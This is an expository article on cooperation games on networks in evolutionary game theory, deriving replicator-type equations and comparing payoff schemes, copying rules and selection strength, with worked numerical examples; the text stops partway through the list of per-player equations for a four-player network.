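# Cooperation games on networks: deriving and using replicator-type equations

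## The game, the network and the equation for a mixed population

A cooperation game on a network is a mathematical model of individuals who can help or exploit the few others they deal with. Each individual, or player, sits at one node of a network and plays the same simple game with every player it is linked to. A player who cooperates gives up some of its own payoff to raise the other player's, while a player who defects does neither. Behaviour that brings a higher payoff then spreads by reproduction or imitation. The models belong to evolutionary game theory, which grew out of John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on animal conflict.

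In this theory, a player can have a strategy without thinking. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* (Coggan and Page, 2022) reviews the theory's use in cancer research, where a cooperator can be a cell that makes a growth factor its neighbours also use, and a defector can be a cell that uses the growth factor without making any. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) lists vampire bats that donate blood meals to roost mates and people who hold back from overfishing as examples of cooperators.

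In the standard equation, cooperators die out whenever the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, which is not the case on a network.

### Four payoffs

Two players meet, and each cooperates (C) or defects (D). Four numbers describe what a player can earn:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player cooperates** | R | S |
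| **Player defects** | T | P |

The letters stand for the reward for mutual cooperation, the sucker's payoff, the temptation to defect and the punishment for mutual defection. The game is symmetric, so the same table gives the other player's payoffs when the roles are swapped.

In the donation game, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. Iyer and Killingback explain it with two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks, and who each choose whether to donate blood. If both donate, each gets b − c (R). If only one donates, the donor gets −c (S) and the recipient gets b (T). If neither donates, both get 0 (P). The running example uses b = 5 and c = 1, so R = 4, S = −1, T = 5 and P = 0.

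Defecting earns 5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Defecting is therefore better by exactly 1, the cost c, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn 0 each while two cooperators earn 4 each. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, which is any game with T > R > P > S. The donation game is a special case because the gain from switching to defection is the same against both kinds of opponent. Coggan and Page call this property "equal gains from switching", and it simplifies the algebra below.

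Two differences between the payoffs do most of the work from here on. Madeo and Mocenni (2018), in *Self-regulation promotes cooperation in social networks*, write them as

σ_C = R − T and σ_D = P − S.

σ_C is the gain from cooperating instead of defecting when the other player cooperates, and σ_D is the gain from defecting instead of cooperating when the other player defects. Both measure the advantage of doing what the other player does. In the running example, σ_C = −1 and σ_D = 1.

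Other sign patterns give other games. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and getting home is worth b to each. Clearing the road costs c, which they split if both shovel. With b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs are R = 4.5, S = 4, T = 5 and P = 0. A driver does better to stay in the car if the other shovels (5 against 4.5), but to shovel if the other stays in the car (4 against 0). Both differences are negative (σ_C = −0.5, σ_D = −4), so the best reply is to do the opposite of the other player.

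In a coordination game, both differences are positive, so each player's best reply is to match the other's move. Iyer and Killingback's example is a pair of rowers in a double scull. If both row, they arrive in time for a party and each gets 2b − c. If only one rows, they arrive late and each gets a benefit of b/2, but c is subtracted from the rower's payoff. If neither rows, they drift and get nothing. With b = 5 and c = 4, this gives R = 6, S = −1.5, T = 2.5 and P = 0, so σ_C = 3.5 and σ_D = 1.5.

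### Who plays whom

A network is a list of which players meet. It can be drawn with a dot for each player and a line between each pair who meet. Consider an example with four players. Player 1 is joined to each of the other three, and players 2 and 3 are also joined, so player 4 meets only player 1.

The adjacency matrix holds the same information as a table. It has one row and one column per player, and the entry a_vw is 1 if players v and w share a line and 0 if they do not:

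| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros on the diagonal mean that nobody plays against themselves. A player's neighbours are the players with a 1 in that player's row, and the degree k_v of player v is the number of neighbours, which is the sum of the row. (The entries can also carry weights, or differ in the two directions, if one player counts a relationship for more than the other does. Plain zeros and ones are enough to define degree.)

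In a regular network, every player has the same degree, k. The network drawn above is not regular, but replacing the line between 1 and 3 with one between 3 and 4 would make it a ring, where every player has degree 2. Drawing every possible line would make it the complete graph, where every player has degree 3. Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, treat the complete graph as the network version of a mixed population, because every player meets every other.

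### From reproduction to the replicator equation

The equation for a mixed population comes from Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They assumed that each individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it to its offspring, and that an individual's payoff is the rate at which it produces additional individuals. Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, credit the name "replicator equation" to Schuster and Sigmund in 1983.

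Let n_C be the number of cooperators, n_D the number of defectors and N their total. Write f_C and f_D for the average payoffs of the two groups, and a prime for the rate of change over time. Then

n_C' = f_C n_C and n_D' = f_D n_D.

The share of cooperators is x = n_C / N. The whole population grows at the average rate f̄ = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D, so N' = f̄ N. Differentiating the quotient n_C / N gives

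x' = x(f_C − f̄).

This is the replicator equation: a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. With only two strategies, f_C − f̄ equals (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and the equation becomes

x' = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

Next come the payoffs. In a mixed population a random opponent cooperates with probability x, whoever is asking, so

f_C = Rx + S(1 − x) and f_D = Tx + P(1 − x).

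Subtracting, f_C − f_D = (R − T)x − (P − S)(1 − x), or σ_C x − σ_D(1 − x). Collecting the terms in x gives the form to remember:

**x' = x(1 − x)[(σ_C + σ_D)x − σ_D].**

The equation does not require births and deaths. Taylor and Jonker also allowed for individuals who switch to strategies that are doing well, although their explicit derivation uses reproduction.

The four payoffs enter the equation only through two differences. *On the Structure and Stability of Boundary Mixed Steady States* (Mocenni, Moraes and Santos, 2026) uses the general fact behind this, which is that adding a constant to both payoffs in one column of the table does not change the dynamics, because cooperators and defectors who meet the same opponent gain equally. One can therefore subtract T from the left column and S from the right, leaving σ_C and σ_D on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

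The simplification removes the dilemma from the donation game. The reduced table gives a payoff of −1 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, whereas mutual defection was regrettable in the original game only because R > P. The replicator equation for a mixed population does not depend on R − P. Accordingly, *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses "prisoner's dilemma" for every game in which defection dominates, whether or not mutual cooperation would have been better.

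### What happens in each type of game

The share x stops changing where the right-hand side is zero. That always happens at x = 0 and x = 1, because a strategy that nobody uses has no one to reproduce it. It can also happen in between, at

x* = σ_D / (σ_C + σ_D),

provided this value lies between 0 and 1, which requires σ_C and σ_D to have the same sign.

Which rest points attract the population depends on the behaviour of the equation near x = 0 and x = 1. When cooperators are very rare, the equation is approximately x' = −σ_D x, so they die out if σ_D is positive and spread if it is negative. When defectors are very rare, their share y = 1 − x approximately follows y' = −σ_C y, so they die out if σ_C is positive and spread if it is negative. The signs of these two differences together give four outcomes.

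| Type of game | Signs | Outcome in a mixed population | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | σ_C < 0, σ_D > 0 | All defect | Donation game, b = 5, c = 1 |
| Snowdrift | σ_C < 0, σ_D < 0 | Both strategies persist at x* | b = 5, c = 1: x* = 8/9 |
| Coordination | σ_C > 0, σ_D > 0 | All cooperate from above x*, all defect from below | Rowing, b = 5, c = 4: x* = 0.3 |
| Harmony | σ_C > 0, σ_D < 0 | All cooperate | Helping that also pays the helper |

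So about 89% of the snowdrift drivers end up shovelling, wherever the population starts, as long as both types are present. In the rowing game, rowing disappears if fewer than 30% of the population row at the outset, even though two people who row together earn 6 each and two who drift earn nothing.

These are the only four types, except for ties, where one of the differences is exactly zero. With three strategies there are 49 types, according to Chen and colleagues, and the full classification for more than three is still open. Some network studies use a tie by setting R = 1, T above 1 and S = P = 0, which makes σ_D zero and the equation x' = σ_C x²(1 − x). Defection still takes over, but the last cooperators disappear much more slowly.

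For the donation game σ_C = −c and σ_D = c. Their sum is zero, there is no interior rest point at all, and the equation shrinks to

**x' = −c x(1 − x).**

The right-hand side is negative for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point. The ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x), falls exponentially at rate c. EvoLudo's *Well-mixed populations*, a page of simulated examples, shows a prisoner's dilemma that starts with 99% cooperators and ends with none. In the running example, with c = 1, a population starting with 99% cooperators would reach an even split after 4.6 units of time (the natural logarithm of 99) and fall to 1% after 9.2.

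The average payoff is (b − c)x, here 4x, so over the same stretch it drops from 3.96 to 0.04. Selection acts on the difference in payoff between cooperators and defectors, not on the population's average payoff. The benefit b does not appear in the equation because in a mixed population cooperators and defectors receive it equally often. Raising b from 5 to 500 would therefore not delay the collapse of cooperation.

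This result depends on assumptions of the classical equation, which Madeo and Mocenni (2013) list in *A New Mathematical Model for Evolutionary Games on Finite Networks of Players*: a very large population, random meetings, usually one payoff matrix for everybody, and players who each stick to a single strategy. Coggan and Page name three ways cooperation might survive without assumptions of this kind: the population can be finite, players can meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance, or the benefit can stop being proportional to the number of cooperators. Wang and colleagues add that cooperators and defectors can coexist in a prisoner's dilemma without any network if random shocks hit the payoffs of the whole population at once. A network is therefore one of several possible ways to sustain cooperation, and the assumption it removes is that meetings are random.

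### One player's mix, or the share of cooperators?

Suppose x = 3/4 for the four players in the drawing. Taylor and Jonker pointed out that such a number has two possible meanings. Either three quarters of the players always cooperate and the rest always defect, or each player cooperates three quarters of the time. Their mathematics is the same for both. The distinction isn't needed in a mixed population, because a random opponent cooperates with probability 3/4 in both cases, so a cooperator's expected payoff is 4 × 3/4 − 1 × 1/4 = 2.75 per game.

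On the network, the two meanings give different payoffs. If everyone cooperates three quarters of the time, player 4 still expects 2.75 from cooperating with player 1, its only neighbour. If instead three players always cooperate and one always defects, player 4's payoff depends on where the defector is. Player 4 earns −1 if the defector is player 1, but 4 if the defector is player 2. The share of cooperators is 3/4 in both cases, so it no longer determines what each player earns.

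If x is a player's own mix, each player v has its own level of cooperation x_v, and the model has as many equations as players. Madeo and Mocenni use this model. Their system reduces to the classical equation on any network if payoffs are averaged over neighbours, all players have the same payoff matrix, and all start from the same mix.

If x is instead the share of cooperators, each player holds one strategy at a time and changes it by an update rule, such as copying a neighbour who earns more. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reviews this line of work, which goes back to Nowak and May's 1992 simulations on a lattice. Ohtsuki and Nowak derived a single equation for x on a regular network, which required tracking how often cooperators have cooperators as neighbours. Their equation approaches the classical replicator equation as the network's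 degree grows without limit.

Two different constructions are called the "replicator equation on graphs". For the donation game, the basic per-player equations lead to full defection on any network in which everyone has a neighbour, while the equation for the share of cooperators can favour cooperation under some copying rules if b is large enough relative to c.

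## Specifying the model: payoffs, copying rule and strength of selection

The two "replicator equations on graphs" give different results for the donation game because they come from different models. Before deriving either equation, a modeller has to decide how to combine a player's payoffs from several neighbours into one number, how players change strategy in response to payoffs, and how strong that response is. Degree affects all three decisions.

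### Summed or averaged payoffs

Let π_vw be the payoff that player v earns in the game with player w. The summed payoff of player v is

**Π_v = Σ_w a_vw π_vw,**

where a_vw is the adjacency-matrix entry, so only neighbours count. The averaged payoff is **Π_v / k_v**, the same total divided by the player's degree.

For the donation game, set x_v = 1 if player v cooperates and x_v = 0 if it defects. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) gives the summed payoff as

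Π_v = −k_v c x_v + b Σ_w a_vw x_w.

A cooperator incurs a cost c for each neighbour, and every player receives a benefit b from each neighbour who cooperates. Dividing player v's total payoff by its number of neighbours, k_v, gives b times the share of neighbours who cooperate, minus c if v cooperates.

On a regular network, the choice between summed and average payoffs makes little difference. Everyone has k neighbours, so each player's sum is k times their average. The ranking of players stays the same, and only the gaps between their payoffs grow. For networks with unequal degrees, Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, find sums more natural. Some people have more relationships than others, perhaps through better social skills or more opportunities, and sums let them benefit from the extra relationships.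 Averages make sense if time is limited, so that someone with many neighbours meets each of them less often, or if every relationship takes effort to maintain.

However, averaging makes the value of a donation depend on the donor's position in the network. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures*, worked this out on a star, where one player (the hub) is linked to each of the others (the leaves) and the leaves have no other links. With four leaves, b = 5 and c = 1, a leaf that cooperates loses 1 and raises the hub's average by 5/4 = 1.25. A hub that cooperates lowers its own average by 1, or 0.25 per leaf, and each leaf gains 5. The recipient therefore gains 1.25 times the donor's loss when a leaf donates and 20 times when the hub does. If payoffs are summed instead, the factor is 5 for everyone. Maciejewski and colleagues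 conclude that averaging makes players in different positions play different games, whereas summing makes them play the same game at different rates. In their view, only sums allow a meaningful comparison between networks with unequal degrees.

When each player's payoffs are summed over its games, adding a constant to every entry of the payoff table can change who copies whom. Suppose the hub and one leaf cooperate and the other three leaves defect. The hub receives 5 from the cooperating leaf and pays 1 to each of the four leaves, so it earns 1, while a defecting leaf earns 5. If 2 is added to all four entries of the table, the hub earns 9 because it plays four games, and a defecting leaf earns 7 because it plays only one.

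| | Sum, original | Sum, 2 added | Average, original | Average, 2 added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Hub (cooperates)** | 1 | 9 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| **Defecting leaf** | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

If players copy neighbours with higher sums, the hub can switch to defection in the original game, and a defecting leaf can switch to cooperation after the change. But the change leaves σ_C at −1 and σ_D at 1, so it makes no difference in a mixed population.

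Adding a constant m to every payoff adds m k_v to the summed payoff of a player v with degree k_v. The gap between the sums of players v and w changes by m(k_v − k_w), which is zero for every pair of neighbours only if their degrees are equal. In this star, the order of the sums reverses once m exceeds 4/3. Every player's average payoff rises by m, so the gaps between averages do not change.

Many papers rescale their payoffs, for instance to R = 1 and P = 0, and treat the step as harmless. Luthi and colleagues warn that with sums it is not, and their simulations confirm that a shift of 1 visibly changes the level of cooperation. Their remedy is to subtract from each game the payoff π_γ that a player could guarantee itself by playing safe:

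Π̃_v = Σ_w a_vw (π_vw − π_γ).

The safe choice is to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, which guarantees P, and to cooperate in the snowdrift game, which guarantees S. In the star, the change raises P from 0 to 2, so the corrected payoffs of the hub and the defecting leaf stay at 1 and 5. With this scheme, adding a constant to all payoffs or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the dynamics unchanged, as in the classical replicator equation. Well-connected players can still gain or lose more than others.

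Luthi and colleagues also changed the probability of copying. In a common rule, a player copies a better-earning neighbour with a probability equal to the payoff gap divided by a scaling factor, which is the range of payoffs in one game times the larger of the two players' degrees. Suppose a cooperator's neighbours all defect, and each of them exploits three cooperators. With b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator switches with certainty if it has three neighbours, but only with probability 0.58 if it has six. Having more exploiters should not make a cooperator less likely to switch. Luthi and colleagues therefore divide the payoff gap by the difference between the most the neighbour could earn and the least the player could earn, which gives certainty in both cases.

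The corrected scheme suits models in which the zero point of the payoff scale is arbitrary. If the constant stands for a real cost of maintaining relationships, plain sums with that cost written into the payoff table are the better choice, because the corrected scheme would cancel it. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, treats the constant as a real participation cost for each neighbour, and finds that even a fairly small cost removes the advantage that hubs otherwise give to cooperators.

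With averaged payoffs or corrected sums, adding the same constant to all four payoffs does not change the outcome. Adding constants to single columns of the table, as the simplification for the mixed population did, can still change it if players copy each other, even on a regular network, because two neighbours can have different numbers of cooperators around them. For the same reason, the benefit b, which dropped out of the equation for a mixed population, can matter on a network.

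### Comparing one's own options or copying a neighbour

In the per-player equations, each player adjusts its own mix of cooperation and defection by comparing what each would earn, given what its neighbours currently do. Madeo and Mocenni derive this behaviour by imagining an infinite population inside each node. Each member holds one strategy, plays against members of neighbouring nodes and reproduces only within its own node, so strategies never spread along the links.

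The choice between summing and averaging payoffs has little effect in this kind of model. A player compares both strategies against the same neighbours, so a constant added to every payoff raises both equally and cancels. Summing multiplies the difference between the strategies by the number of neighbours, k_v, so well-connected players adjust faster. In the donation game, defection always has the higher payoff, by c with averages and by k_v c with sums.

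A player who copies instead uses information about what its neighbours do and earn. A neighbour may earn more because of its position, so copying it can lower the player's payoff. In the star with 2 added to every payoff, a defecting leaf earns 7 and its cooperating hub earns 9. If the leaf copies the hub, the leaf's payoff falls to 6.

For genes, copying is the obvious model, since offspring inherit a strategy and settle nearby. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) also applies it to people, who may reconsider their strategy and adopt one that works for someone they know. A player can compare its own options only if it knows, or can find out, what the other strategy would earn. The extreme version of this comparison is best response, in which a player switches to whichever strategy would earn more against its current neighbours. *Evolutionary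 game theory*, a 2009 review by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, classes best response as innovative because it can introduce a strategy that nobody is using. Copying cannot do that and, strictly speaking, neither can the per-player equations, because under them a player who starts with no cooperation at all never begins to cooperate.

### Four copying rules

A model of copying must also specify who copies whom. Ohtsuki and Nowak compare four update rules, each of which changes at most one player at a time. "Fitness" below is a positive number that rises with payoff.

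Birth-death updating:

1. Pick one player from the whole network, with probability proportional to fitness. (Payoff enters here.)
2. Pick one of that player's neighbours at random.
3. Give the neighbour the first player's strategy.

Everyone competes to reproduce in step 1. But the number of cooperators changes only when a cooperator replaces a neighbouring defector or vice versa, so the competition that matters is between neighbours.

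Death-birth updating:

1. Pick one player at random to die.
2. Pick one of its neighbours, with probability proportional to fitness. (Payoff enters here.)
3. Fill the empty place with that neighbour's strategy.

Here the competitors are the neighbours of the player who died. They are two steps away from each other.

Imitation updating:

1. Pick one player at random to reconsider its strategy.
2. Pick one member of the group made up of this player and its neighbours, with probability proportional to fitness. (Payoff enters here.)
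3. Give the player the strategy of whoever was picked, which may be its own.

The player now competes with its neighbours, and they also compete with each other.

Pairwise comparison:

1. Pick one player v at random.
2. Pick one of its neighbours, w, at random.
3. Let v adopt w's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + exp[−δ(Π_w − Π_v)]), where δ is the selection strength. (Payoff enters here.)

Only v and w compete. If their payoffs are equal, v copies w with probability 1/2. This probability rises towards 1 as w's payoff advantage grows, but v sometimes copies a neighbour who earns less.

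A long ring with cooperators on one stretch and defectors on the rest shows what difference the competitors make. With b = 5, c = 1 and summed payoffs, a cooperator at the boundary earns 3 and the defector next to it earns 5. Away from the boundary, cooperators earn 8 and defectors earn 0.

Under birth-death and pairwise comparison, the boundary cooperator (3) competes with the boundary defector (5) and is at a disadvantage. Under death-birth, the boundary cooperator (3) competes with an inner defector (0) if the boundary defector dies, and an inner cooperator (8) competes with the boundary defector (5) if the boundary cooperator dies. Cooperators have the advantage in both cases. Imitation also includes the payoff of the player who is reconsidering, which reduces this advantage. The last column below gives the resulting movement of the boundary for fitness exp(δ × payoff) and δ = 0.01.

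| Rule | Contest that decides the outcome | Places cooperators gain per 100 they lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death-birth | Between neighbours of the empty place | 103.0 |
| Imitation | Between a player and all its neighbours | 100.7 |
| Birth-death | Between two adjacent players | 98.0 |
| Pairwise comparison | Between two adjacent players | 98.0 |

Under birth-death and pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes with its neighbours, who also receive its donations. Under death-birth, it competes with individuals two steps away, who receive nothing directly from it if the network has no triangles. The benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation therefore depends on the copying rule.

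A population might also mix the rules. Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed updating in structured populations*, study networks where each step is death-birth with a fixed probability and birth-death otherwise. They cite a result by Zukewich and colleagues that, on regular networks, cooperation can evolve with any nonzero share of death-birth steps if b/c is high enough.

The rules also favour different positions, even when payoffs have no influence. Suppose one player on the four-leaf star has a new strategy and all players have the same fitness. By Brewster and colleagues' formula, the probability that the strategy spreads to all five players under death-birth is 1/2 if it starts at the hub but only 1/8 if it starts at a leaf. Under birth-death, the probabilities are 1/17 from the hub and 4/17 from a leaf. Maciejewski and colleagues explain the reversal. Under death-birth, all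 players live equally long on average, and the hub has many neighbours whose places it can fill. Under birth-death, all players reproduce equally often, but leaves can replace only the hub, so the hub rarely keeps its strategy for long. On a regular network of N players, the probability is 1/N from every position under both rules.

Papers name the rules inconsistently, so it is better to identify a rule by its steps. The "death-birth" rule in *Evolutionary game theory* includes the updating player among the candidates, which makes it imitation in Ohtsuki and Nowak's terms. Maciejewski and colleagues describe a pairwise comparison as an imitation process.

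Two numbers describe most of these rules: how many neighbours a player consults and how much weight it gives its own payoff. In *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (2023), a player that consults all k neighbours follows the death-birth rule if it gives itself no weight, and the imitation rule if it gives itself a weight of 1/(k + 1). A player that consults one neighbour, and chooses between itself and that neighbour in proportion to exponential fitness, follows the pairwise-comparison rule. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) extends this to group games, using one number for how many groups a player samples and another for how many members it consults in each.

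Differences between copying rules have caused confusion. Nowak and May reported in 1992 that a lattice strongly promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice often inhibits it in the snowdrift game, which ought to be the easier game for cooperators. But Nowak and May's players always copied the highest earner in their neighbourhood, while Hauert and Doebeli's compared themselves with one random neighbour and, if it earned more, copied it with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. *Evolutionary game theory* reports simulations of both games under both rules. When the two games used the same rule, the effect of the lattice varied with the temptation T in much the same way in both.

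### Selection strength

The usual way to turn payoff into fitness is

**F_v = exp(δ Π_v),**

where Π_v can be the sum or the average. At δ = 0 everyone has fitness 1 and payoffs have no influence. As long as δΠ_v is small, the exponential is close to a straight line:

**F_v ≈ 1 + δ Π_v.**

For the boundary players on the ring, who earn 3 and 5, the exponential form gives fitnesses of 1.0305 and 1.0513 at δ = 0.01, and the straight line gives 1.03 and 1.05. At δ = 1 the exponential gives 20.1 and 148.4, and the straight line gives 4 and 6. The exponential form has the advantage of keeping fitness positive even if payoffs are negative. Ohtsuki and Nowak write fitness as 1 − w + wΠ_v, which is the straight-line form with δ = w/(1 − w), apart from a common factor that cancels.

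Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) point out in *Universality of weak selection* that δ changes only the speed of evolution in the replicator equation for a mixed population. On networks, it can also change the outcome. Its effect depends on whether payoffs are summed or averaged. On a regular network, summed payoffs with strength δ are equivalent to averaged payoffs with strength kδ. On an irregular network, summing can make selection weak for most players and strong for hubs. In the running example, a cooperating hub with 1,000 cooperating neighbours earns 4,000, so with δ = 0.001 its fitness is about 55, while a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour has a fitness of 1.004.

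Most of the theory assumes weak selection. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) defines a result as holding under weak selection if it holds to first order in δ as δ approaches zero. One reason for the assumption is that reproductive success depends on many things, and *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) argues that any one component is likely to be a small perturbation. The assumption also makes the mathematics manageable.

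At δ = 0 strategies spread by chance alone, a process known as neutral drift. A single cooperator in a random position then takes over a network of N players with probability 1/N. For small δ this fixation probability becomes

1/N + δ × (effect of the game),

and selection favours cooperation if the effect of the game is positive. To calculate the effect, one averages the payoff differences between competitors over the patterns that neutral drift produces. Drift does not depend on payoffs, so the network and the copying rule are enough to determine how often neighbours share a strategy. The payoffs come in afterwards. *Public goods games on any population structure* takes advantage of this to switch from averages to sums: the drift calculation stays the same, and only the payoff formula changes.

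Without weak selection this separation fails, because the payoffs shape the patterns and also depend on them. N players can form 2^N patterns. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient general method exists for arbitrary selection strength unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Under weak selection they need only solve a system of linear equations.

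Not every copying rule has a weak-selection limit. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) assumes that the probabilities of replacement vary smoothly with δ. Wu and colleagues exclude rules under which players never copy someone who earns less, because such rules always follow the direction of selection, however small δ is. This excludes the proportional rule used in simulations by Luthi and colleagues and by Masuda, so weak-selection theory does not directly predict their results. For the smooth rules they cover, Wu and colleagues show that the first-order effect on fixation in a mixed population is the same apart from a rescaling of δ, provided the copying probability or fitness has a nonzero slope at zero payoff. On a network, the rules can differ even at first order, as the ring shows, because they make different players compete with each other.

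How small δ must be depends on the question. Allen and colleagues found their weak-selection formula highly accurate in simulations with 100 players and δ = 0.025. With c = 1, this δ gives a fitness cost of 2.5%, close to that measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. Wang and colleagues give an example of the effect of a larger δ, using a 100 × 100 lattice with death-birth updating, R = 1, T = 1.7 and S = P = 0. At δ = 0.01 the population behaves much as under neutral drift and soon settles on one strategy, whereas at δ = 0.1 cooperators and defectors coexist in shifting clusters.

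The effect of weak selection also depends on the population size, N. Theorists often let δ go to zero and N to infinity, and *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (2016) treats the order of these two limits as a modelling choice. Cox and Durrett (2015), in *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, compare different strengths of selection on lattices in three or more dimensions whose opposite sides join up. Take a million players in three dimensions. If δ is close to zero but well above about 1/10,000, the share of cooperators follows a partial differential equation, which describes how it varies from place to place. If δ is well inside the range from about 1/1,000,000 to 1/10,000, an ordinary differential equation for the overall share is enough. If δ is well below about 1/1,000,000, selection has no visible effect.

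The table sets out which type of equation each combination of choices leads to.

| Modelling choice | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| Players compare their own options, averaged payoffs | One differential equation per player |
| Players compare their own options, summed payoffs | The same equations, with player v's rate of change multiplied by k_v |
| Players copy, everyone is everyone's neighbour, large population, weak selection | The replicator equation for a mixed population, apart from its speed |
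| Players copy, large regular network with few short loops, weak selection | Approximately one equation for the share of cooperators, with payoffs that depend on k and the copying rule |
| Players copy, large lattice in three or more dimensions, δ small but well above the first dividing line | A partial differential equation for the local share of cooperators |
| Players copy, unequal degrees, weak selection | Linear equations that give the critical ratio (b/c)*, but in general no exact single equation for the share |
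| Players copy, strong selection | Simulation, except on special networks |

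## Deriving one equation for each player

Players who compare their own options can move in different directions at the same time, so a network of N players needs N equations. Madeo and Mocenni derived such a system in 2013, and later papers build on the version in their 2015 paper, *Game Interactions and Dynamics on Networked Populations*. The derivation applies the reasoning behind the classical replicator equation inside each node.

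### A population inside each node

In the infinite population that Madeo and Mocenni imagine inside each node, x_v is the share of members who cooperate. Mocenni (2014), in *Combining evolutionary games with network formation explains emergence of cooperation in biology*, puts the idea in one line: "A mixed player is an infinite population of replicators". (A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself.)

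At each moment, one random member of node v meets one random member of each neighbouring node. Members of the same node never play each other. The member from node w cooperates with probability x_w, so a cooperator from node v expects Rx_w + S(1 − x_w) from that game, and a defector expects Tx_w + P(1 − x_w). Adding these up over all neighbours gives the summed payoffs

f_vC = k_v[Rm_v + S(1 − m_v)] and f_vD = k_v[Tm_v + P(1 − m_v)],

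where m_v = (1/k_v) Σ_w a_vw x_w is the neighbours' average level of cooperation. In effect, player v plays k_v games against one average neighbour.

Consider three players in a row, with each end linked only to the centre. They play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, and everyone starts at 0.9. A cooperator from the centre meets two cooperators with probability 0.81, one with probability 0.18 and none with probability 0.01. Its payoffs in these cases are 8, 3 and −2, which average to 7 when weighted by their probabilities. The formula gives the same result, 2 × (5 × 0.9 − 1) = 7, because the payoffs from separate two-player games add up. In a group game where the second cooperator adds less than the first, m_v alone would not be enough to calculate the average payoff.

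Next, the members reproduce. Over a short time τ, a member with payoff f produces τf additional members on average, and all of them stay in the same node and inherit its strategy. (If f is negative, the group shrinks.) The cooperators in node v therefore multiply by 1 + τf_vC. The node as a whole multiplies by 1 + τΠ_v, where Π_v = x_v f_vC + (1 − x_v)f_vD is the average payoff of its members. The new share of cooperators is

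x_v(t + τ) = x_v(t) (1 + τf_vC) / (1 + τΠ_v).

Subtracting x_v(t) and dividing by τ gives the change per unit of time:

[x_v(t + τ) − x_v(t)] / τ = x_v(f_vC − Π_v) / (1 + τΠ_v).

As τ goes to zero, the denominator goes to 1, which leaves

**x_v' = x_v(f_vC − Π_v).**

This is the replicator equation again, with the average taken over the members of one node instead of the whole population.

For the centre of the path, f_vC = 7, f_vD = 9 and Π_v = 7.2, so x_v' = 0.9 × (7 − 7.2) = −0.18. A time step of 0.1 gives a change of −0.105 per unit of time, a step of 0.01 gives −0.168, and a step of 0.001 gives −0.179. With a finite step, large donations from the neighbours enlarge both groups inside the node, which makes their shares change more slowly. If b were 500 instead of 5, a step of 0.1 would give a change of only −0.002. Someone running a simulation with coarse steps could therefore conclude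 that a high benefit protects cooperation, even though the differential equation does not contain b.

The internal population can be an actual group, such as a colony whose members interact only with members of neighbouring colonies, or a hypothetical one that describes a single individual's inclinations.

 

The equation can also describe how one player learns. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) writes it as a system that takes in a payoff for each strategy and adjusts the player's mix of strategies accordingly. The network then affects learning only through the payoffs. Under every reading, the internal population is infinite, so chance plays no role. x_v can approach zero but never reach it, whereas a node with 20 members could lose its last cooperator by chance.

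The same derivation works for more than two strategies. Madeo, Mocenni and colleagues (2019) point out in *The role of self-loops and link removal in evolutionary games on networks* that N players with M strategies need N(M − 1) equations, because each player's shares must add up to 1. The number can grow quickly. In Mocenni's model of bacteria, each of N bacteria chooses which other bacterium to connect to, so it has N − 1 strategies. Ten bacteria, with nine strategies each, would need 80 equations.

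### The equation for two strategies

With only cooperation and defection, f_vC − Π_v equals (1 − x_v)(f_vC − f_vD), as in the classical derivation. The payoff difference is

f_vC − f_vD = k_v[(R − T)m_v − (P − S)(1 − m_v)] = k_v[(σ_C + σ_D)m_v − σ_D],

and the per-player equation becomes

**x_v' = x_v(1 − x_v) k_v[(σ_C + σ_D)m_v − σ_D].**

This equation differs from the equation for a mixed population in two places. The factor k_v is new, and the square bracket contains the neighbours' average m_v instead of x. A player's own level of cooperation does not appear in the bracket, because members of a node never meet each other.

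For the four-player network described earlier, the equations are:

- x_1' = x_1(1 − x_1)[(σ_C + σ_D)(x_2 + x_3 + x_4) − 3σ_D]
- x_2' = x_2(1 − x_2)[(σ_C + σ_D)(x_1 + x_3) − 2σ_D]
- x_3' = x_3(1 − x_3)[(σ_C + σ_D)(x_1 + x_2) − 2σ_D]
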